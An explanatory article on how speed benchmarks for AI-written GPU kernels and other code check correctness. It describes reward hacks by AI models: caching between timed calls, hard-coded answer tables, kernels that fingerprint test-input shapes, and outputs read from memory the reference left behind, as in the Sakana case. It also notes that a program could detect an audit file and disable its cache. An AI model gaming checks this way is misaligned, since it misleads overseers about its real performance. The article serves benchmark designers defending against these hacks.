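# Correctness Checks in Speed Benchmarks for AI-Generated Code

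## What a speed benchmark measures and why it needs a correctness check

In a speed benchmark for AI-generated code, an AI system writes a program for a given job and is scored on how much faster that program runs than an existing one. Most such benchmarks concern GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) and do most of the arithmetic in modern machine learning. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab argues in its web introduction to the benchmark *KernelBench* that even a 5% gain saves real energy and money at the scale of a service like ChatGPT. Other benchmarks cover other kinds of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, describes AlgoTune, whose 154 tasks include file compression, encryption and convex optimisation. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) contains 722 small programs, some taken from weather, plasma-physics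 and molecular-dynamics codes.

Running time is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it doesn't show whether a program is fast because it skips part of the job.

### The parts of a speed benchmark

In an example route-finding benchmark, the designer's task description specifies a program that takes a graph (here a map of places joined by roads of known length) and two of its places, and returns the shortest route between them. The benchmark uses 10 fixed graphs. A reference program that the designer trusts supplies the correct answers and the baseline time, which is 50 milliseconds (ms) per call. The AI system reads the description, usually along with the reference program's source code, and writes a candidate program.

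The harness handles the rest. It is the code that runs the candidate, times it, checks its answers and computes the score. It starts with a few warm-up runs and discards their times. A program's first calls are slow regardless of its quality, because the operating system is still loading the code and the data have not yet reached the processor's fast memory.

The harness then times the candidate on each of the 10 graphs 100 times, 1,000 calls in all, because a single reading varies with whatever else the machine is doing. In *Performance measurement methodology in AgentKernelArena*, the chip maker AMD describes averaging 100 measured runs after 10 warm-up runs for much of the suite. Budanaz and colleagues take the median, which a few extreme readings hardly affect, and count a difference from the baseline only if a statistical test confirms it. They also put the timer in a separate judging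 program so that no candidate reports its own time. When the code runs on a GPU, the main processor hands over a kernel and continues without waiting, so the harness must keep the clock running until the GPU has finished.

The harness also compares the candidate's answers with the reference program's. For routes, it would confirm that the returned roads exist and then compare lengths, since two different routes can be equally short. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so numerical results need a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct.

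The score is the speedup, the reference program's time divided by the candidate's time on the same work:

speedup = reference time / candidate time

Suppose a candidate searches from both ends of the route at once and takes 25 ms per call. This is a real improvement over the reference's 50 ms, with a speedup of 50/25 = 2×. The 1,000 timed calls take 25 seconds instead of 50. A candidate that takes 100 ms per call has a speedup of 0.5×.

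Because speedup is a ratio, a slow reference program raises it just as a fast candidate does. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) timed AI-written kernels against a reference running in the GPU's faster mode for matrix multiplication, which takes one line of code to switch on. On tasks that chain several operations, the average speedup of the same GPT-5.5 kernels fell from 1.67× to 0.88×, which means they were slower than the reference on average. A correctness check can't detect a slow reference, so the benchmark's designer also has to choose a fair baseline.

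### KernelBench

Much of the later work starts from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which sets 250 tasks, each a piece of machine-learning code in PyTorch, a widely used Python library. A hundred tasks consist of a single operation such as a matrix multiplication, another hundred chain several operations, and 50 are complete neural-network architectures. The AI system receives the PyTorch code, which also serves as the reference program, and returns a replacement that should produce the same outputs, typically using GPU kernels the system wrote itself.

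Each task fixes the shapes of the inputs (how many numbers they hold and in what arrangement). The harness generates five sets of random inputs, runs both programs on each, and accepts the candidate only if the outputs agree within a tolerance of 0.01 on all five. To measure speed, it runs each program three times as a warm-up, then times 100 runs and takes the mean. The speedup is PyTorch's mean time divided by the candidate's. The headline score is the share of tasks on which the candidate is correct and its speedup exceeds a chosen threshold. Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of AI evaluations, has a version of *KernelBench* that still defaults to five correctness trials and 100 timed runs.

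Testing on five random inputs does not prove that two programs agree, but no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output. Such a procedure would also have to handle programs that never halt, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can recognise those in every case. A proof may still be possible for a particular pair of programs, but Ouyang and colleagues left that to future work. They judged random testing well suited to kernels, which have simple control flow. A pass therefore shows only that the test found no disagreement on the inputs tried, all of which had the same shape. The lab fixed the shapes on purpose because a kernel that serves a single shape can be much faster than a general one, and it wanted specialised kernels that take little effort to produce.

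The first version also had a timing problem because dozens of its tasks finished within microseconds. The fixed time needed to launch a kernel could far exceed the time spent on the computation. *KernelBench v0.1* describes how Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the tasks in the first two levels to take between 1 and 15 ms. The ReLU task, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms.

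### Why running time needs a check on the answers

A program can save time by spreading the same work better over the hardware or by doing less work. For example, one KernelBench task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except along the diagonal. The PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix and carries out a full multiplication, including all the unnecessary multiplications by zero. Candidates from several AI models instead scaled each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry. This gives mathematically the same result, and the speedup was more than 12×.

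Now suppose a route-finding candidate takes 5 ms because it stops at the first route it finds, without looking for a shorter one. This program has also removed work, and its measured speedup is 10× whether the missing 45 ms of searching was needless or essential to the job. If a benchmark scored time alone, the winner for any job, including route-finding, encryption and matrix multiplication, would be a program that immediately returns an empty answer.

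A speedup is therefore meaningful only for programs that give correct answers. The Stanford lab wrote that "incorrect but fast code is not useful" and calculated speedups from correct samples only. A check of this kind is a correctness gate, which means that a program that fails it gets no credit for speed. The harness in *AutoKernel* (2026) measures a kernel's performance only after the kernel passes five stages of correctness tests, including a sweep over 8 to 10 input configurations.

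The correctness check that takes the least extra computation would reuse the answers from the timed runs. It catches a program that returns an empty answer, but the timed inputs are otherwise poor tests because designers repeat a few of them many times to get reliable timings. The 1,000 timed calls in the route-finding benchmark contain just 10 different problems. If the AI system has access to the 10 graphs, it can write the 10 routes into the program. If it doesn't, the program can still store each route after the first call and return it for the other 99. All 1,000 answers are right in both cases, so comparing them with the reference program's answers doesn't detect either shortcut. Budanaz and colleagues measured a 5,309× speedup on fixed inputs for a program that stored its result, and 20× for the same program on new inputs.

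The timed answers can mislead by accident. The candidate that stops at the first route it finds gives 10 right answers if that route happens to be the shortest on each of those 10 graphs. An AI system given only its test results could produce such a program without intending to cheat.

The remedy is to check correctness on separate, held-out problems that are never shown to the person or model writing the candidate. Because these problems are not timed, the harness can use each one once and vary them freely without affecting the speed measurement.

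### Three questions behind one speedup

A report that a program is "2× faster and correct" may be answering any of three questions:

1. Are the answers on the timed inputs right?
2. Are the answers right on new problems?
3. Is the program also fast on new problems?

Comparing outputs from the timed runs is a reliable check of the timed answers only if a program has to use its input to pass. Softmax, for instance, turns a list of numbers into shares that sum to one, so the mean of its output is the same for every list of a given length. A program asked for that mean can return the constant without reading the numbers. Such a program is correct and skips only unnecessary work, so the fault lies in the task. Outputs close to zero cause a different problem. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, dropped the KernelBench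 tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01. With a tolerance of 0.01, a program that returned only zeros would have passed them. Among the tasks they adopted from older benchmarks, Budanaz and colleagues found 18 that a program had passed while ignoring its input.

Checking whether programs stay correct on new problems takes a separate test, and the results of such tests vary widely. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares KernelBench's original check, which uses five random inputs and fixed shapes, with a much stricter one. The original check accepted 93.7% of a large collection of kernels. Of those it accepted, 1,487 failed the stricter check, while only 14 kernels failed the original check and passed the stricter one. The 1,487 kernels may still be useful, because the stricter check also fails kernels for faults that ordinary use might never expose,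 such as breaking down on inputs as large as a million. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) describes a search for fast kernels in which the harness reran nearly every new best program on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme values. Of the programs it checked, 95.9% passed and 1.8% definitely failed. The two papers tested different kernels in different ways, so neither result is a general failure rate. Together they show that a program can pass the original tests and still be wrong elsewhere, and that how often this happens depends on how the programs were produced.

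New test inputs expose a faulty program only if they differ from the old ones in a way that affects whether its output is correct. In one HPCAgent-Bench task, programs had to find the first number in a list that exceeds a threshold. The AI systems could read the code that generated the lists, which always put the only such number in roughly the middle third. Twelve of the 36 final programs searched that section first. They were right on every list this code could produce, but would be wrong if a list also had an earlier match. Budanaz and colleagues caught them with a second, hidden generator that added an earlier match.

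Hidden tests are not yet the norm. Budanaz and colleagues compare 20 benchmarks, including their own. Six of them hide the inputs used to judge correctness or speed, and three base the final grade on inputs that were not used in the optimisation.

A correctness check does not show whether a program will also be fast on new problems. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) tested this with three AI models that worked to improve GPU kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. Each model worked in a search loop, which repeatedly proposes programs, scores them and keeps the best. The loop measured speed on a few configurations, meaning particular sizes and settings of the problem. Gallego then ran each program the loop had kept on one configuration it had never measured. On the measured configurations, 53 programs had beaten their starting point by at least 5%. On the new configuration,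 16 of those 53 no longer did so. Two of the 16 gave wrong answers, and the other 14 were correct but had lost their speed advantage.

In two of the 14 cases, the starting program was already close to the hardware's limit on the new configuration, which left no room for a gain. Others ran slower than the program they started from. One kernel for a cryptographic multiplication ran at 2.10× on the measured configuration and 0.34× on the new one. The model had rewritten a shared subroutine in a way that increased speed when each thread used it three times. The new configuration used it 15 times, and the kernel ran out of the processor's fastest storage. Gallego used a single chip and one search per task and model, so the proportion of 16 in 53 is rough. But a gate that checked only answers would have passed all 14, which is why Gallego advises designers to measure speed on held-out configurations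 as well.

Designers differ on whether to time programs on the hidden inputs as well. Zhang and colleagues use their hidden inputs only to check correctness and time programs on the original ones, so that their speedups stay comparable with published KernelBench results. Budanaz and colleagues draw new inputs for the final grade and time the program on those too. Both choices are defensible, but they support different claims. If a route-finding program passes a correctness check on held-out graphs and shows a 2× speedup on the 10 timed graphs, the designer has good evidence that it finds shortest routes in general, but has measured its speed only on those 10 graphs.

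## How a program can look fast without doing the work

A speedup is false when the saved time comes from the way the benchmark runs and would vanish in ordinary use. The program may still give only right answers during the test, because it can get them without doing the full computation. It might reuse results from an earlier call, look them up in a list in its own code, exploit a regularity in the test data, or read them from memory that the reference program has just filled. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 235 GPU problems, documents some AI-written programs that tamper with the timer or grader. The programs described below mostly leave the benchmark's code unchanged.

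### Caching between repeated calls

Caching means storing a result from one call and returning it in a later call instead of computing it. In the route-finding benchmark, it takes only a few extra lines:

```
saved = {}

shortest_route(graph, start, end):
    if (graph, start, end) not in saved:
        saved[graph, start, end] = full_search(graph, start, end)   # 50 ms
    return saved[graph, start, end]                                 # 0.01 ms
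```

The first call on a graph does the full search and takes 50 ms, as long as the reference program. The other 99 calls on that graph look up the stored route in 0.01 ms each. The average is

(50 + 99 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.51 ms

which gives a speedup of 50/0.51 = 98×, although the search is no faster than before.

Because the lookups take almost no time, the false speedup is close to the number of repeats. It would be 192× with 200 calls per graph and 833× with 1,000. A real improvement gives roughly the same speedup no matter how many times the harness repeats the call, so a score that rises with the number of repeats suggests that the program is caching results.

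Warm-up runs remove this sign. If the harness first runs the candidate on the same graph and discards those times, it discards the time of the only full search. All 100 timed calls are then lookups, and the speedup is 50/0.01 = 5,000× for any number of repeats. Reporting the median has the same effect even without a warm-up, because one slow call in 100 doesn't move the median. Both practices do give stable timings for a program that runs the full search on every call.

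A slow first call is weak evidence of caching, since a program that does the work on every call also has a slow first call. A new graph is a better test, because the cached program goes back to 50 ms. *Omokage* (2026), a study of AI agents that write GPU kernels, uses this test in its review instructions. A reviewer who suspects a cache makes two calls with different inputs.

With a cache, the score also doesn't show how fast the underlying program is. If the candidate's own search takes 150 ms, three times as long as the reference program's, it still scores 5,000× after a warm-up. The 5,309× program that Budanaz and colleagues tested contained a real 20× improvement, but nobody could have known that from its score on fixed inputs.

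Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, used AI agents to optimise part of a language model, and some early runs reported speedups above 1,000×. An agent had written a cache that looked up each input tensor (a block of numbers) by its identity, without reading its contents. The harness passed in the same tensors at the same memory addresses on every repeat, so after the first call the program returned the stored output. The team then forbade such caches, and its final kernel for the same job achieved a 92.68× speedup.

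Which check can catch a cache depends on how the cache recognises an input. A cache that compares the input's contents always returns the right answer, so only the timing can expose it. Comparing memory addresses is quicker, but the cache then returns the old answer if the harness writes new numbers at the same address, which a correctness check can catch as an ordinary wrong answer.

The correctness check can itself fill a cache. *SOL-ExecBench* describes agents whose programs computed the result once during the initial check, kept it in a global dictionary and copied it out during the timed runs. In the route-finding benchmark, this would give a 5,000× speedup without any warm-up if the harness checked and timed the same graphs. Other programs returned a placeholder that computed its contents only when the harness compared it with the right answer, after timing had ended.

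Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) that models can also learn caching during training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes programs, a script scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of program more likely. A program that failed any test scored zero or less. Programs that passed every test scored between 1 and 2, with higher scores for those that used fewer processor instructions than the model's other attempts at the same problem. To get stable readings, the script did warm-up runs and averaged several measured runs, but it didn't isolate the runs from each other.

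One problem asked whether a text reads the same backwards, ignoring spaces and punctuation. The model wrote an ordinary solution and added one line above it that turned on Python's built-in least-recently-used cache with no size limit, so the cache kept every answer. After the first run on a text, the program only had to look up the stored answer. Requiring the program to pass every test did not catch this, because all the answers were right.

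### Answers stored in a table

Memorisation means writing the answers to known test inputs into the program itself:

```
answers = {
    (graph_1, start_1, end_1): route_1,
    ...
    (graph_10, start_10, end_10): route_10
}

shortest_route(graph, start, end):
    return answers[graph, start, end]    # 0.01 ms
```

This program scores 5,000× with or without a warm-up, because even its first call is a lookup. Repeating the calls doesn't change the score either, but the table is visible in the source code and grows with the number of test problems. The program stops with an error on an eleventh graph. A more careful version would run the full 50 ms search for any graph missing from the table, so it would be right on every graph but fast only on those in the table.

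To build such a table, the program's writer has to know or guess the test inputs. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels that run on specialised AI chips, lists memorising disclosed test cases among the exploits it defends against. Keeping the cases secret isn't always enough to prevent this. Asked for the nth Fibonacci number, the model that Feng and colleagues trained wrote a dictionary of the answers from n = 0 to n = 30 and one line to look them up. They attribute the table to knowledge from the model's pre-training. The model only had to include enough numbers to cover the tests. Programs of this kind failed on new inputs and sometimes gave wrong results.

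Programmers often calculate values in advance to save time later, so using a table isn't cheating in itself. If the task description limited n to 30, the Fibonacci table would be a complete solution and its speed would be real. A table is a fault when it covers the tested inputs but not all the inputs the task description allows.

### Shortcuts that hold only for the test data

Test data often have regularities that the task description doesn't promise. Suppose every road in the 10 graphs happens to be 1 km long. The shortest route is then the one with the fewest roads, and a program can ignore the lengths:

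```
shortest_route(graph, start, end):
    return route_with_fewest_roads(graph, start, end)    # 10 ms
```

The speedup is 50/10 = 5×. The program computes every answer afresh and takes as long on the first call as on the hundredth. It also passes on new graphs if all their roads are the same length. It fails when two places are connected both by a direct road of 10 km and by a route of two 2 km roads.

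In KernelBench's ReLU task, the test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so ReLU had no negative numbers to replace with zero and the correct output was identical to the input. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged. The kernel passed the standard check with a reported speedup of 374×, the highest Zhang and colleagues saw in the benchmark. When they reversed the sign of the inputs, the correct output became zero everywhere, and the kernel's answers were off by as much as 1.0.

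This is unlikely to have been an accident. The prompt included the code that generated the test inputs, so the model had access to their range and dimensions. Its kernel used a form of fingerprinting: it skipped the work only if the input had exactly those dimensions and ran a proper ReLU on anything else. A tester who tried other sizes would have found nothing wrong.

Another kernel by GPT-5.5 gave correct answers, but its speed depended on the regularity. The task was a cumulative product, which replaces each number in a row with the product of all the numbers up to that point. Each row held 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1. Within about 150 multiplications, the product becomes too small for the number format and rounds to zero. The kernel filled the output with zeros in advance and stopped processing a row as soon as the product reached zero. It had a speedup of 4.3× and passed the hidden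 tests.

Zhang and colleagues count this kernel as a reward hack. One of the two AI models they used as judges held that it would give wrong answers on larger numbers, but that is mistaken. If the product never reaches zero, the kernel never stops early. If it does reach zero, every later product is also zero, unless the row contains an infinity or an undefined value. Only the speedup depends on the test data. On numbers very close to 1, the kernel has to work through the whole row and is no faster. Timing the kernel on different data can reveal this, which a correctness check on ordinary numbers would miss.

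Before skipping work, the cumulative-product kernel tests whether the product is zero, which is the condition that makes stopping safe. The ReLU kernel instead tests the input's dimensions, which are unrelated to whether the input contains negative numbers.

A fast program can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to its speed. In another task, a model had to average a loss over about a billion random predictions. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, wrote a kernel that paired most of the predictions with the wrong target values. The average hardly changed, so the kernel passed with a speedup of 8.3×. Using the right targets would probably have taken about as long. Under the review rules in *Omokage*, a fault counts as reward hacking only if it gains speed or score, so this one would be a correctness bug. Either way, the program must get no credit, because its answer is wrong.

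### Answers left in reused memory

Programs constantly request memory and give it back. To save time, the software that manages memory often hands out a recently returned block without clearing it. Suppose the harness runs the reference program, copies its route for later comparison and gives back the original block. The candidate then requests a block of the same size:

```
shortest_route(graph, start, end):
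    result = get_memory(size_of_route)    # may still hold the reference's route
    return result                         # writes nothing
```

If a candidate program that computes nothing receives the memory block that the reference program used, the harness finds the correct route that the reference left there. The call takes 0.01 ms, which gives another false speedup of 5,000×. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab lists kernels that do no computation among the common reward hacks on KernelBench.

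A check on held-out problems can miss this failure. A cache or a table won't contain the answer for a new graph, but here the reference program solves the new graph first and leaves the answer in memory. A result that depends on the order in which the programs run is a sign of the problem. If the candidate runs first, the memory block holds something else and the candidate's answer is wrong.

A programming error can also make a program look fast without doing the work. *SOL-ExecBench* describes a program that recorded a sequence of GPU commands to replay during the timed runs. A mismatch between two software libraries left the recording empty, so the replays did nothing and took almost no time. The output memory still held the right answer because the calculation had run once while the recording was being made.

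The best-known case came from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) presented a search loop in which language models translated PyTorch code into GPU kernels and improved them over several rounds. The loop kept kernels that passed the correctness check and showed the fast ones to the models as examples. On 186 of the 250 KernelBench tasks, its kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52× on those tasks. The paper reported speedups of 50× or more for some operations, and the company advertised gains of 10 to 100×.

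Outside programmers soon tried the kernels themselves, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of them. In one test, the kernel's output matched PyTorch's when PyTorch's version ran first, but not when the kernel ran first. A program that computes its own answer gives the same result in either order, so the kernel had evidently been returning PyTorch's answer from reused memory.

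*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that its system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had avoided the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana said it had closed many of the loopholes and was revising its paper and results, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*. Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"* reports that Ha gave Nikkei Asia a new estimate "closer to the 10% to 100% level", which would be a speedup of 1.1× to 2×. The original median of 1.52× was already in that range, but the advertised figures came from the extreme results, where false speedups are concentrated.

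Seven months later, the company published robust-kbench, a stricter benchmark that tests each kernel with several input configurations and starting states. To show why it was necessary, Lange, Sun and colleagues (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, 2025) ran a newer version of their system on 200 KernelBench tasks and measured an average speedup of 3.13×. When they removed the more than 80 tasks they judged defective, the average fell to 1.49×.

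That drop reflects more than cheating. Most of the removed tasks had a PyTorch reference that did needless work, which a candidate can skip without cheating. For one of these tasks, multiplying by a diagonal matrix, Ouyang and colleagues had presented the fast solutions as a real improvement, while the Sakana paper lists a 51× kernel as an exploit. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the kernel is correct and efficient but most of its speedup comes from a wasteful reference program.

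### What the size of a speedup shows

Even a speedup in the thousands can be genuine. One of the kernels that Luo and colleagues submitted picks the 2,048 highest-scoring items from a sequence. If the sequence has no more than 2,048 items, all of them qualify and the scores aren't needed. The kernel checks the length of each sequence and skips the scoring when it can, while the PyTorch reference always calculates every score. In 69 of the 128 test cases, every sequence was short enough, and speedups in those cases reached 5,366×. The average over all cases was 1,101×, about the same as the false figures from the team's early cache. An existing library of optimised kernels was already 52× faster than PyTorch on this job, so a large part of the 1,101× reflects a slow reference.

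Some very high scores come from tasks whose answer never changes. The Sakana team found a kernel with a speedup of 124× on a task that ends by applying softmax to a single number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel wrote the constant into its output. Its source code still contained the loops for the full calculation, which could mislead someone skimming it. But nothing used the loops' result, and compilers normally delete such code, so the GPU probably never ran them.

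Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks whose correct output is always zero. In one of them, the program replaces every positive number with zero, then every negative number. GPT-5.5 identified all three tasks and wrote programs that return zeros without doing the computation, for speedups of 34×, 71× and 235×. Held-out problems can't expose these programs, because the correct answer is always zero.

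Comparing the candidate's time with the least time the hardware needs for the job is a better test than the speedup itself. The Stanford lab estimates this limit from the amount of arithmetic and the amount of data to move. The ReLU task's input holds about 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading them and writing the same number back moves 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 2.7 ms. A genuine 374× speedup would therefore require a reference program that takes at least a second, but PyTorch took 6.97 ms on the Stanford lab's resized ReLU task, even on a GPU with slower memory.

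The limit itself can be wrong. *SOL-ExecBench* calculates it from the dimensions of the input and ignores the values, so it can miss a legitimate saving that depends on the data. A time below the limit therefore leads to a review of both the program and the limit. The comparison also doesn't detect modest false speedups. The route-finding program that ignores road lengths scores 5×, which would be plausible for a correct program.

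## Writing and enforcing a rule against caching

The size of a speedup doesn't show whether a program stores results, so a benchmark designer has to time programs in a way that makes stored results useless. The designer first has to define caching, because nearly every fast program stores something while it runs.

### What the rule forbids

The following rule draws the line at what may persist from one problem to the next:

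> Between calls, a program may keep only data that it could have computed before it received any problem. When a call ends, the program must discard everything that depends on that problem's contents, including partial results.

Any breach of this rule counts as forbidden caching. The test is to imagine resetting the program to its state just after start-up and giving it the hundredth graph first. If it would have to do more work on that graph than it did on its hundredth call, it was caching.

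Dynamic programming resembles the caching that the rule forbids. It solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and storing their results in a table. A route-finding program, for example, may store the shortest distance found so far to each place and look it up thousands of times. The rule allows this because it is part of the computation, as long as the table is discarded when the call ends. If the programmer declares the table one level higher in the code, it survives, and the next call on the same graph takes almost no time. A person or a model can easily do this by accident.

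Constants are easier to handle, because a table of sines, or an expression the compiler evaluates in advance, is the same for every test problem. But the current rule would also allow a table of routes for the 10 test graphs, since that table exists before the first call. Memorisation therefore needs a separate clause, under which data prepared in advance may depend on the task description but not on particular test problems.

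Set-up work, such as compiling the code, reserving memory or trying several versions of a kernel on an announced input size, is also fine if it happens before the program receives a problem. The task description determines what counts as a problem. For example, a navigation service can spend a long time processing a road map once and then answer many queries quickly. Keeping the processed map is caching if the task is defined as a new map at every call, but if it is defined as one map and many pairs of places, processing the map is part of the set-up and good engineering. Both definitions make reasonable benchmarks, but different programs will perform best on them.

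Some tasks do need to remember earlier results. A recurrent neural network, for example, carries a hidden state from each step to the next, and some KernelBench tasks used to keep that state inside the program between calls. In version 0.1, Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab made the state an explicit input and output. The same fix works for any task of this kind, because the harness can store the state and pass it in.

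The processor's own caches, which keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units, also persist between calls. An ordinary program has little control over them, so the harness, not the rule, should handle them.

Engineers who run services with many repeated requests would dispute a rule against caching, since caching does much to keep such services fast. Language-model servers, for example, use prefix caching. When many requests begin with the same text, the server processes that text once and keeps the intermediate results. SemiAnalysis' *Prefix caching* describes two ways to handle this in a benchmark. The InferenceX benchmark switches prefix caching off when it runs on random text, to measure the full processing of each prompt. Its companion AgentX, which imitates long sessions with AI agents, leaves the cache on and reports how often it is used, because reuse defines that workload.

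Whether a benchmark should reward caching depends on where the repeated inputs come from. If 30% of the requests to a real route-finding service repeat an earlier one, a caching program is about 1.4× faster in service. In a benchmark that runs the program on each graph 100 times, 99% of the calls are repeats, and the same program scores 98×. The benchmark includes those repeats only to reduce timing noise. A designer who wants to reward caching should publish a realistic pattern of repeats and make it part of the task.

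Developers of adaptive software have a different complaint, which is that the rule stops programs from keeping data about earlier problems even when they store no answers. For example, a program may not record which of its search methods did best on recent graphs. Just-in-time compilers, which translate a program while it runs and improve the parts that run most, do much the same thing for Java and JavaScript. A benchmark designer can exempt the language's own runtime system and let candidates tune themselves on sample problems during set-up. Some legitimate programs would still lose speed, but that seems acceptable because an exception for "useful experience" would be very hard to enforce.

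### MLPerf's ban and its tests

The best-developed rule of this kind comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies compete on how fast their systems run trained AI models. Many of these companies keep parts of their software secret, so reviewers can't rely on reading the code. According to *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the rules prohibit caching of "queries and intermediate data". Including intermediate data matters because a program could get around a ban on stored answers by storing distances instead of finished routes.

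MLPerf needs the ban because its load generator, LoadGen, draws samples from a data set at random with replacement, so the same sample can come up again. Suppose the route-finding harness made 1,000 calls by drawing from a pool of 1,000 graphs in the same way. On average, only 632 different graphs would come up, and the caching program would score a 1.6× speedup from the repeats alone. This false speedup would be hard to spot because 1.6× is a plausible result.

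The first edition of MLPerf's inference rules (2019) also banned benchmark detection and input-based optimisation. These bans cover fingerprinting and memorisation respectively, which a rule against caching alone would miss.

Several tests help enforce the bans. The caching test runs the system once on samples that are all different and once on duplicates. The caching route-finder would take 50 ms per call in the first run and 0.01 ms in the second, while a program that doesn't cache would take about the same time in both. Another test replaces the official random seed, the number that sets the order of the queries, and measures the speed again to detect systems tuned to one order. Reviewers can also replace the reference data with a custom data set.

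LoadGen doesn't normally log outputs during a timed run. This keeps overhead low but leaves the outputs unchecked, so a system could give less accurate answers in the timed run than in the accuracy run. A further test, the accuracy test, logs outputs during a timed run and verifies them.

Submitters run these tests themselves. Following MLPerf's instructions, they copy a configuration file named audit.config into the folder where the benchmark starts, run the benchmark as usual, and then run a script that checks the result. They must do this once for every submission run and upload the logs. The stated aim of the tests is to establish a basic level of compliance with some of the rules and help detect anomalies, as a complement to outside audits.

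In a list from about 2025, the caching test (TEST04) applied to only three of 12 models: an image classifier, an image generator and an object detector for self-driving cars. Eight models required the test of logged answers (TEST01). Three large language models had a separate test (TEST06), and one older language model had none. For the nine models without TEST04, the ban on caching depended on review and good faith. One likely difficulty is that the caching test's comparison is fair only if different samples take about equally long to process, and texts of different lengths don't. If the repeated sample is short, a system that doesn't cache looks as if it does.

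The list has probably changed since then. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* describes results for version 6.1 in September 2026, a round that included several models not on the older list, such as DeepSeek-R1 and a video generator. The tests are still in use. *Submission Generation*, from MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, includes their logs in the required folder structure.

The procedure is weak for AI-generated code because a program could look for the configuration file, which sits in the working folder under a known name, and switch off its cache when it finds it. A company that did this would risk its reputation, but that risk doesn't constrain a search loop. The harness should run any such test itself, in a way the candidate program can't detect.

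### A new problem for every timed call

MLPerf needs a separate caching test because its official run contains repeats. A harness that generates its own problems can leave them out. In the route-finding benchmark, this means replacing the 10 graphs, each called 100 times, with 1,000 graphs called once each, and using other graphs for the warm-up. The caching program now finds nothing in its store. Every call takes 50 ms for the search and 0.01 ms for the failed lookup, so the speedup is

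50 / 50.01 = 1.00×

The candidate that searches from both ends of the route still scores 2×.

Averaging many readings gives steady timings even if the input changes each time. If random disturbances shift each reading by about 5%, the average of 1,000 readings is uncertain by about 0.16%, whether they come from 10 graphs or 1,000. Some graphs are harder than others, but both programs get the same ones, and the speedup is the ratio of their total times. Changing the input also doesn't require running the reference program more times.

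The difficulty is producing enough different inputs. The input to KernelBench's ReLU task takes up 6.4 gigabytes, so 100 different ones would need 640 gigabytes, more than a single GPU holds. The harness has to generate each one between calls, with the clock stopped. Very short calls are harder still, because a second of timing at 2.5 microseconds per call needs 400,000 different inputs. The designer can instead time a few thousand as one batch and use each only once, but the measurement will be noisier.

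Caching can also work when new problems reuse parts of old ones. If the harness keeps the same 10 road maps and changes only the start and end points, a program can store the processed maps and avoid most of the work. To prevent this, a new problem has to differ in every part that takes a lot of computation to process.

### Removing what earlier calls left behind

When inputs must repeat, the harness can try to clear the program's memory between calls instead. The most thorough way is to run each call in a new process, which erases results stored in global variables. The program also loses its warm-up, and for a short job the start-up takes far longer than the work itself. Files on disk and background programs survive the restart, so the harness has to block or remove those too.

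A partial measure is to keep the same process but create a new program object for each call. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), which ranks AI models by the efficiency of their code, shows how much caching this catches. It timed programs by 13 models in seven languages, including solutions to 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each solution first had to pass a correctness check. The harness then called it repeatedly on the same input for 1.5 seconds by default and discarded the first 30% of that time as warm-up.

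The harness already had two defences against skipped work. Compilers delete calculations whose results are never used, so the harness combined all the results into a checksum, a single number that depends on every one of them. A compiler can also detect that the input never changes, compute the answer once and reuse it, which amounts to a cache that doesn't appear in the source code. The C++ version prevented this by keeping the compiler from detecting that the input was unchanged.

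Neither measure affects a program that stores its own results, because a stored answer contributes to the checksum just as a computed one does. The Java, C# and Python versions of the harness also reused one object for all calls. On one problem, a Java solution took 31 nanoseconds per call, compared with 2.5 microseconds in C++.

Rua and colleagues then searched all 8,720 accepted LeetCode solutions and reviewed every hit by hand. They found 31 solutions, on three problems, that kept a table between calls; 29 were in Java or C#. The models had written each solution in a single attempt without timing feedback, so most of the 31 were probably ordinary dynamic programming with the table declared in the wrong place. A rule based on whether the author meant to cheat would not have helped.

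The team reran 30 of the 31 solutions with a new object for each call, and they became 30 times slower at the median. The other solutions to the same problems slowed by only 1%. However, creating a new object doesn't clear a table shared by the whole class, and it also takes time.

*PerfArena* also flags any solution at least twice as fast as the median of its rivals, but this caught only 13 of the 31 cases of caching. On one problem, most of the Java and C# solutions stored results in a table, so the median itself reflected caching. Caching hardly changed the ranking of the models, because it affected few problems and the ranking counts how often a model wins, not by how much. It would have had a larger effect on a benchmark that averaged speedups.

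Some caches recognise an input by its memory address. The harness can counter them by writing new contents to the old address, which makes the stored answers wrong, or by copying the old contents to a new address, which forces the program to compute the answer again. The table gives the results for the route-finding benchmark, measured after a warm-up and excluding start-up time.

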